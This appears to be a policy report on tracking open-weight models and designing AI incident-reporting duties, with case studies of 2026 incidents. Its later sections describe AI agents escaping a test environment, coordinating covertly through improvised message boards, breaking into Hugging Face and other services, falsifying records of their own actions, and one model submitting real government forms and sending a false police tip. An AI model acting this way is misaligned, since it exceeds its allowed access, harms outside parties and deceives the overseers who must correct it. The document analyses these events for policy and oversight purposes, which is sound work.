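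Test results don't yet show whether distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on the hardest exploits. That would make sense if American models refuse to demonstrate such work, because a model trained on their answers can't learn from answers they don't give. But Kimi K3 could also have done poorly because its developer put less effort into cybersecurity. There would be better evidence if American companies blocked distillation effectively. If distillation is the main cause, the Chinese lag should then grow over the next few releases.

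### A watch procedure

The best time to test an open model is before its weights are public. Z.ai announced a delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. It held them back for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A regulator can keep a list of developers that have recently had a leading open model, follow their announcements and ask for early access. A week was enough for a limited joint test of Kimi K3.

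Someone should save a model's files, licence and developer's description on the day it is released, because the developer can later change or delete the page. Most of this is on Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing models. The page is worth checking directly because other sources may describe the model differently. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the model's licence as MIT, a standard licence with very few conditions, but its repository page lists a licence called "glm-5.3".

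Download counts are a rough guide to how quickly a model is spreading. One company's automated systems may download the same model hundreds of times, and a single download can supply thousands of users. The counts also exclude copies on other sites and people who use the model through a hosting company. A sudden rise compared with the developer's previous model is more informative than the total.

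Tracking also has to cover derivatives, the modified versions that other people publish. Some are only compressed to run on smaller machines, some have been trained further, and some have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Hugging Face links derivatives to the original model, but relies largely on uploaders to declare which model they started from.

No regulator can test every further-trained version of a model. Suppose a model has 400 such versions, and 5% of them have become much better at a dangerous task. A regulator that tests 30 at random has about a 79% chance of including at least one of these (1 − 0.95^30). If only 1% have improved that much, the chance is about a quarter. Random testing should therefore supplement tests of the most popular versions and any whose description mentions a risky skill.

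A regulator could start a hands-on test when any of the following happens:

- A developer announces an open model that it says beats the best existing one at a risky skill, such as finding software flaws.
- A new open model comes within 3 points of the open record on Epoch's index.
- A version without refusals, or with extra training in a risky skill, becomes one of a model's ten most downloaded derivatives.
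- A model small enough for a consumer graphics card matches one that the regulator already considers dangerous.

The last condition matters because many of the best open models are too large for a home computer. GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, about ten times the memory of a high-end consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for such cards match the frontier within a year.

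A first evaluation result within a week of a model's release is realistic. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro seven days after the model came out, though its report on GLM-5.2 took about three weeks. Computing costs are unlikely to be the obstacle, though the same low prices also benefit attackers. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it tested them against.

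### The dispute over open release

AISI lists several benefits of open models. Organisations can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to specific tasks and rely on them not to change. Researchers can also study the weights directly, which some safety work requires. Regulators benefit too, since CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large companies.

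People disagree most about cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

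An experiment that Epoch AI reported in October 2026 supports the concern about speed. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws first, but they also have to get the fixes onto every machine. For software that people update slowly, a six-month lag between closed and open models may be too short.

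In Washington, much of the debate is about who uses Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use them, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs acknowledge that the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, but consider them a security risk that would take years to remove. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

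Such a ban could reduce the risk of hidden flaws and of dependence on foreign suppliers, but criminals can download the same weights whatever the procurement rules are. More American open models would give companies an alternative, but each strong one would also need testing before release. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly don't cover open models so far.

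## Designing a duty to report AI incidents

A government can test an openly released model at any time, but it usually learns of an event inside a company only if someone reports it. How much it learns from the reports depends on how lawmakers write the duty to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) breaks the design of such a duty into seven choices and examines incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table lists the choices and compares a voluntary aviation system with the state laws that make companies report data breaches.

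| Choice | Options | Aviation Safety Reporting System | State data-breach laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning or accountability | Learning | Accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or other outsiders; a regulator, another agency or a private body | Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers report to NASA | Companies report to the state's attorney general |
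| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Breaches that have happened |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then deleted | Open |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | NASA passes on safety lessons | The state can take action against the company |

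### Learning or accountability

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American air travel, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Many pilots didn't want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power over pilots.

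NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. The system has received more than 2 million reports and has revealed hazards that other sources missed.

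The same design did badly on the railways. NASA also runs a confidential system for rail workers, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Companies still had to agree to take part, so choosing a recipient that couldn't punish anyone wasn't enough. AI developers may be more like the railways than the airlines, because they compete intensely and have shared little about their models and training data. AI developers also have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

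The data-breach laws require a company that loses customers' data to tell the state's attorney general, who can investigate and sue. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that these laws reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

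Neither system would serve the other's purpose well. A pilot who expected a fine would write a shorter and vaguer report, while a company that faced no penalty might not report a breach at all. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both purposes, and they suggest building a separate one for each.

Another purpose of AI incident reporting is to help a government limit the damage while an incident is still going on. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that it can coordinate containment if necessary. This notice can be one paragraph long, but a report meant for learning needs to explain the cause, which may take months to find. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie cyber reporting rules to public policy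 purposes. The same advice applies to AI, because a single form with a single deadline will probably arrive too late for containment and too early for learning.

### Who reports and who receives

Developers are the obvious choice to report AI incidents because they have the logs and know their models best, but they don't see every incident. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. AI service providers often build on another company's model, so a duty that covers only developers will miss incidents that users report only to the provider, unless the provider passes them on. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this by making developers tell downstream companies and users how to report. China has required providers of generative AI services to give users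 a way to report problems since August 2023.

Openly released models are a harder case because the developer may have no contact with the people who run them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. They cite an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, its victims and the security companies they hired would know about it long before the model's developer.

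Extra reporting channels can help even when most reports come through a single channel. The FAA receives reports of aircraft hitting birds and other animals through one central system and at least ten others. Air traffic staff supplied only 7% of the reports in its database, but they added information to another 7% that others had already submitted. A second account may be especially useful for an AI incident, because the developer can see what the model did but the victim can see the damage it caused.

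Adding reporting channels can also cause confusion. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap. AI reporting could become similarly fragmented. Developers already report to different authorities in different states, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House's new task force on advanced AI put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing another process. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model. It takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then passes each one to the right agency. An AI centre could do the same with one form, sending lessons to a non-regulator and possible violations to a regulator.

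### Which events count

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers both safety and fundamental rights, while American rules deal mainly with safety and security. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, makes a finer distinction for AI agents. These federal agencies are responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and the security of civilian infrastructure, respectively. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI. The ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

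Under these practices, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise limits its operator had set, either to define the task or to keep humans in charge. It counts even if nobody outside the company notices any effect. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or the information on it is the target. A single event can be both, as these examples show:

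| Event | Control incident | Cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals a model's weights | No | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that its operator had forbidden | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An agent breaks into another company's server without instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending out private files | No | Yes |

In the last example, the agencies treat the agent as having followed an attacker's instructions. The distinction makes sense for research, since a model that does something harmful unprompted needs a different remedy from one that is easy to trick. It is less useful for deciding whether a company must report. Investigators may need days to find out whether hidden text influenced an agent, and a company could favour whichever explanation spared it from reporting. A mandatory rule should therefore cover both kinds of incident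 and let investigators classify them later.

The agencies don't define "significant", and they leave a scale of severity for future work. Vague terms do little harm in voluntary guidance, but companies can exploit them in a law. When American car-safety rules were unclear about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that their cars' problems concerned safety. One later recalled cars for the faults the regulator had identified.

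A government could also require developers to report new capabilities before anyone has used them to do harm. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives by the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make developers report capabilities that could materially help someone attack important software or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They would also have to report evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Moran's office argues in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with such systems.

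These reports could be the most useful ones for a regulator looking for capability shifts. But "could materially enable" is broad, and every new leading model might meet the test. Companies also have a voluntary arrangement that covers "capabilities of concern", along with vulnerabilities and threats. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as members of this arrangement but found it unclear how they use it.

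The 24-hour proposal defines an incident more precisely. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe enough. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims. For instance, if a developer had claimed that its model couldn't help a novice make a pathogen, a laboratory test in which it did would be an incident, even if nobody got hurt. The definition adapts to each model without lawmakers having to predict the next danger. Its weakness is that a developer who makes few claims has little to report, so someone would have to check the claims before release.

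### Events inside the company

Developers use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and agents can cause trouble during training and testing. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that reporting rules cover all these stages. Earlier warning is a good reason to cover them all. If a company's best model is six months from release, a rule that covers only released models delays the first possible report about it by six months.

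Developers can object that testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. If developers had to report to the government every time testers succeeded, a company that tested thoroughly would look more dangerous than one that hardly tested. California's SB 53 and the federal bill both try to avoid this by excluding deception that a model shows in tests designed to elicit it. The federal bill's exclusion is narrower because it doesn't apply if the behaviour indicates what the model would do in normal use. Many safety tests are meant to find that out, so a developer could argue either way about almost any result.

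A rule based on where the effects occur would be easier to apply. If a model misbehaved inside a sealed test, the developer would record it and include it in a periodic summary. If the model's actions reached a real website, another company's computers or the developer's own working systems, the developer would report the event separately, whatever the test was for. Several incidents in 2026 began as tests and had effects outside them. California already has a basis for the summaries, since large developers must send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

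### Near misses

The federal practices define a control near miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near misses are usually far more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. A regulator who waits for harm therefore has very few events to learn from and may learn about problems too late.

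The main objection, based on the same numbers, is that reports of near misses could overwhelm the people who read them. Suppose AI developers have 10 harmful incidents in a year and 300 times as many near misses. Fully analyzing all 3,000 near misses at 10 hours each would take 30,000 hours, or the work of about 18 full-time analysts. If analysts instead spent 15 minutes on each report and selected 5% for full analysis, the work would take 750 + 1,500 = 2,250 hours, which one analyst could not finish in a year but two could. A government could afford that, although quick sorting will sometimes discard an important report.

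AI could also produce many more near misses than a hospital does. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and a safeguard blocks a forbidden action in one of every 10,000, they will produce 100 near misses a day. Reporting each one individually would be pointless, but developers could report the first case of each new kind in detail and send monthly counts of the rest.

Under the US House of Representatives bill, a near miss in most categories counts only if harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as a third party's actions or luck. This would limit the number of reports and pick out the most alarming ones. But it leaves out cases in which a safeguard worked, and a rise in such cases might be a sign that models are getting better at something dangerous. The bill partly makes up for this by making a model's attempts to evade oversight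 or get around safeguards reportable in themselves, but a user's attempt to get help with a weapon wouldn't count if the safeguards stopped it.

On balance, the case for including near misses is convincing as long as reporting them takes little effort and carries no penalty. Wei and Heim found broad agreement among safety researchers that people should face no punishment for reporting their own near misses, since no harm occurred.

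### Mandatory or voluntary

Mandatory reporting rules bring in a lot of information. Manufacturers, who must report, send about 90% of the reports in the main American database on the safety of medicines and medical devices. In most industries, reporting is mandatory for severe harm and voluntary for the rest, and AI laws have followed this pattern so far. The table is based largely on Kodama and Chen's summary for laboratory staff in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026) and on the text of the federal bill.

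| Rule | Events covered | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | European AI Office |
| | Death | 10 days | European AI Office |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | European AI Office |
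| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | A new AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
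| Federal bill | Attempts to evade control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities and some near misses | 7 days, or less for imminent danger | Secretary of Commerce |

Illinois also gives developers less time to report than California does. The state and EU duties depend on compute thresholds, but under the federal bill the Commerce Department would choose which models and developers to cover, using thresholds based on capability or anything else it considered suitable.

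The federal bill is far from becoming law. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and a referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and Moran will have to reintroduce it. According to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), a separate Senate bill on tracking AI incidents had no co-sponsors when introduced in July.

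In practice, which events must be reported matters more than the deadlines for reporting them. According to GovAI, California officials said that one of the most prominent incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. California's list of reportable incidents mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, which a breach may not cause. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

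Reporting deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident. Suppose a company takes 60 days to notice an incident involving one of its agents. Under a 15-day rule, the government hears about it by day 75. A 72-hour deadline would move that to day 63, but halving the detection time under the 15-day rule would move it to day 45. In one 2026 case, detection took about two months, so a requirement to monitor agents properly could speed up reporting more than a shorter deadline would.

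Penalties vary too. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to report, but only if the developer is "large" under the law's revenue test. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must also report but don't face that fine. The federal bill allows penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so a report that was 30 days late could cost up to $60 million.

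### Candid reports and legal liability

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A legal duty can force a company to send a report, but it can do little to make the report candid. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports as evidence. Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves less to report.

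A safe harbour reduces this fear by limiting how a report can be used against the person or company that sent it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends one for AI companies. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests that companies pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours before adopting them widely.

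The objection to protecting companies that report their own incidents is that they could escape responsibility by confessing. A pilot who reports a mistake may lose a career if treated badly, while a large AI developer has lawyers and can absorb a fine. Victims may also have no way other than these reports to find out what the company knew.

Moran's bill would stop anyone from using a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit, prosecution or administrative case. Victims could still sue using information they obtained independently, and the developer's ordinary logs and emails could still be used as evidence. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the developer gains little by moving an embarrassing fact into the report if the original record still exists.

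Another clause in the bill, which is harder to defend, would stop federal, state and local governments from using the information "to regulate" the developer that supplied it. The clause has an exception for preventing risks to national security or public safety, but lawyers could argue for years about its scope. A regulator that received clear evidence that a model below the threshold was dangerous might face a legal challenge for placing it under extra duties, which would defeat much of the purpose of early warning.

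A narrower safe harbour would be better. It could keep the text of a report out of court if the report was filed promptly and in full, exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and leave regulators free to act on the facts. Companies might be a little less candid, since they would know that a report could lead to new rules. But new rules usually apply to competitors as well, so they deter reporting less than a lawsuit does.

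Employees need protection of their own. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests a channel that removes identifying details so that engineers can describe failures without fear of retaliation. Full anonymity makes it difficult to ask follow-up questions, so NASA's method of contacting the reporter first and deleting the name afterwards is probably better. It will protect people less well in AI than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly similar routes but perhaps only a dozen people know about a particular failure in an unreleased model.

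### Secrecy and public knowledge

None of these laws gives the public automatic access to reports. California exempts them from public-records requests, though its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. The EU has confidentiality rules for information that companies give to regulators. The US House of Representatives bill would exempt reports from federal, state and local disclosure laws. The Commerce Department would tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if there were imminent or ongoing danger. The bill has no procedure for telling other developers or the public what went wrong.

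Incident reports sometimes need to be kept secret. A report may describe an unfixed software flaw or explain how someone got a model to help with a weapon. It may also contain trade secrets, which companies will resist writing down if a competitor can get a copy.

But secrecy also has drawbacks. Other developers can't avoid a failure they don't know about, as the 1974 air crash showed. Researchers can't check whether a regulator is taking reports seriously, and regulators may prefer not to publicise incidents that make them look bad. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

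Much of this conflict disappears if different people get different information at different times. Anyone whose systems or data an agent has affected should be told immediately, because they may need to change passwords or shut something down. The regulator needs the full report. Other developers need the technical cause as soon as it is safe to share, and the public can have a summary once the company has fixed the flaw. Readers can often guess which of a few leading developers was involved, so the regulator might as well name the company in that summary unless there is a specific reason not to.

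### After the report

A report is useful only if someone investigates it and checks that the company has fixed the problem. The EU has the most detailed procedure. A developer that follows the Code of Practice must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective measures, and the developer must keep the documentation for at least five years.

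GovAI thinks current rules still fall short and makes seven recommendations. Existing rules and proposals cover some of them already:

| GovAI's recommendation | What already exists |
|---|---|
| Make reports of near misses mandatory | The federal bill would cover some; the federal practices include them voluntarily |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The federal practices cover all three; California covers some deception of the developer |
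| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | The EU has no such requirement |
| Make it easier to tell which agent did something | The federal practices recommend detailed logs, which would help |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The EU requires them to keep documentation; the federal practices recommend preserving evidence |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | The federal bill would create a broad one without a pilot |
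| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | The EU requires developers to report corrective measures but not to share lessons routinely |

Independent investigation would probably make the biggest difference. When a developer investigates itself, it decides which logs matter and when to stop looking. GovAI says the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. The US National Transportation Safety Board shows how an outside body could do better. It investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, and it lets the companies involved take part, which gives them a reason to cooperate because they get access to information about the accident.

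An AI version would need staff who can reconstruct an agent's actions from very large logs, and the methods are still immature. It would also need to know which company to approach. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as unfinished work. Until someone settles that, a developer and its customer could each see an agent misbehave and assume the other will report it.

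## What the incidents of 2026 showed about reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Both companies and a team of outside researchers have published accounts, so readers can check the reporting rules against what happened. Other incidents that year show how long developers took to notice what their agents had done, and then to tell anyone.

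### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was sealed off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and gained access to Hugging Face's servers. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with those from the company's full report, as given in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

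| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents on an internal OpenAI system. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI's security team opens an incident. |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the system and resumed testing. Agents set up a new message board. |
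| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected. |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility. |

Hugging Face had also reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For three days after contacting Hugging Face, OpenAI believed it might be one of the victims.

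A report would probably have been most useful in late May. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen signs of it weeks earlier. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorised internet access within 15 days of noticing it, a regulator would have known by mid-June, about a month before the break-in. That duty might also have led someone at the company to ask what the agents were doing.

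### How the known scale grew

When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it described an autonomous system of AI agents that had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable "pre-release" model, but didn't say how many agents had taken part.

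Three days later, AI executives and researchers were asking for more information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. On 28 July OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face then published its own 23-page report, and on 5 August OpenAI staff told a security conference about the message board.

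The number of agents became public only on 26 August, when METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Until then, people had generally assumed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI gave no number in its report, but confirmed that METR's was accurate.

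A regulator that had received one report on 21 July and closed the file would have missed the most important fact for judging capability, which is that hundreds of agents divided up the work without being told to. A break-in by one agent is mainly evidence of hacking skill, but this kind of coordination is evidence of an ability that tests of single agents may not measure at all. The EU's requirement for regular updates is therefore more valuable than it may look.

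The case also shows a limit of compute thresholds. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the prototype was responsible for most of the attack. The agents that caused the most trouble had also used very large amounts of reasoning, which counts as inference compute. A regulator could have learned little about either difference from a training compute figure.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

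At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The state's attorney general has announced a separate investigation.

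California's rule on deceptive models might still apply if the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified some records of their own actions, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the falsifications were small experiments, so the state could reasonably say they didn't show a materially higher risk. METR published this finding 16 days after Snow testified, which is another reason to let officials revisit a decision when new evidence arrives.

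State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and stricter bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. The New York and Illinois laws will not fill the gap in January, because they use essentially the same definition as California. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

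In the EU, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of incidents before they became public. In Anthropic's similar incident, one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had later judged the companies' disclosures insufficient and begun an inquiry.

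Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI was obliged to notify anyone. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Fischer and Presta doubt that the break-in counts as a serious incident, because it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

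The other difficulty is that the main model was unreleased. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions but, as MLex (2026) reports, it is unclear how the Act applies when a model escapes from a test its developer thought was contained.

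Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The paper's full title ends with "If We're Lucky", which suggests that they consider the reporting duty fragile.

Without GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack would probably have been much the same, but it would have been harder to argue that OpenAI had to report it. DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller European technology companies, points out that Sol's provider has duties under the Act because the model is available in Europe. Sol's part in the attack was minor. When OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board, it found 1,074 records from the prototype and 122 from Sol, which accounted for about 10% of the total.

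A duty that starts when a model is released would never have applied to the prototype, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it. Developers may keep more of their strongest models internal if those models are mainly useful for research. Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify the position through the Code of Practice, new guidance or a separate reporting mechanism. Guidance would be quickest, but an amendment to the Act would be safer if a court later decided that the exemption covered escaped models.

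Until someone settles the question, each company decides for itself. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes two cases that OpenAI did not formally report to the AI Office. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, outside researchers said that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public library of software, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. OpenAI may be right, but it was judging its own conduct, and the AI Office had no formal report to check that judgement against.

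### Where the time went

The table shows how long the developer took to notice each of four incidents and how long it then took to tell someone. Hoefer gives the dates for Anthropic's two cases. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the June date for the Medicare breach, and the date of discovery follows from Fischer and Presta's account.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer noticed | Others told | What would have saved most time |
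|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | Faster detection |
| OpenAI agent breaches a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | June | About August | September | Faster detection, then a deadline |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip about a murder to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | Faster detection |
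| Anthropic model files 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government site | May and August | By October | By October | Faster detection |

A legal deadline would have made the biggest difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI waited about a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. A 15-day deadline would have saved about two weeks and a 72-hour deadline nearly four, though about two months had already passed before the company noticed the breach. OpenAI has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

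A deadline would not have sped up disclosure of the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI went public within two days of the alert. For the police tip, a 72-hour limit might have cut about a week from a delay of more than two months. In October the White House task force on advanced AI said that developers must disclose incidents "immediately", but even immediate disclosure would have saved little more time in these two cases.

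The visa case suggests that detecting incidents early can also prevent later ones. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the practice version failed to load, so it found the real form and submitted that. The State Department processed none of the applications. If Anthropic had noticed the first submissions in May and fixed the cause, there might have been none in August.

Under EU and state laws, reports go to a regulator in Brussels, Sacramento or another capital, so a police department or foreign government may not hear about an incident that affected its own systems. Governments could at least publish an address for reporting urgent AI incidents and have someone check it every day.

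Detection has the same problem with false alarms as research scanning. If a monitor checked a million agent runs a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have 1,000 false alarms a day to sort through. Küsters makes a similar point about the Hugging Face case, where some agents had written in their reasoning that what they were doing was probably unauthorised, but staff first acted on signs of unusual activity on OpenAI's computer systems. A regulator could require developers to monitor both agents' reasoning and system activity, and to test regularly how long their staff take to find a planted incident.

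### Reports from outside the company

Outsiders sometimes noticed incidents before the developer did or before it was willing to discuss them. Hugging Face detected the July break-in and announced it four days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The RubyGems researchers published their findings in September, about four months after the events. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

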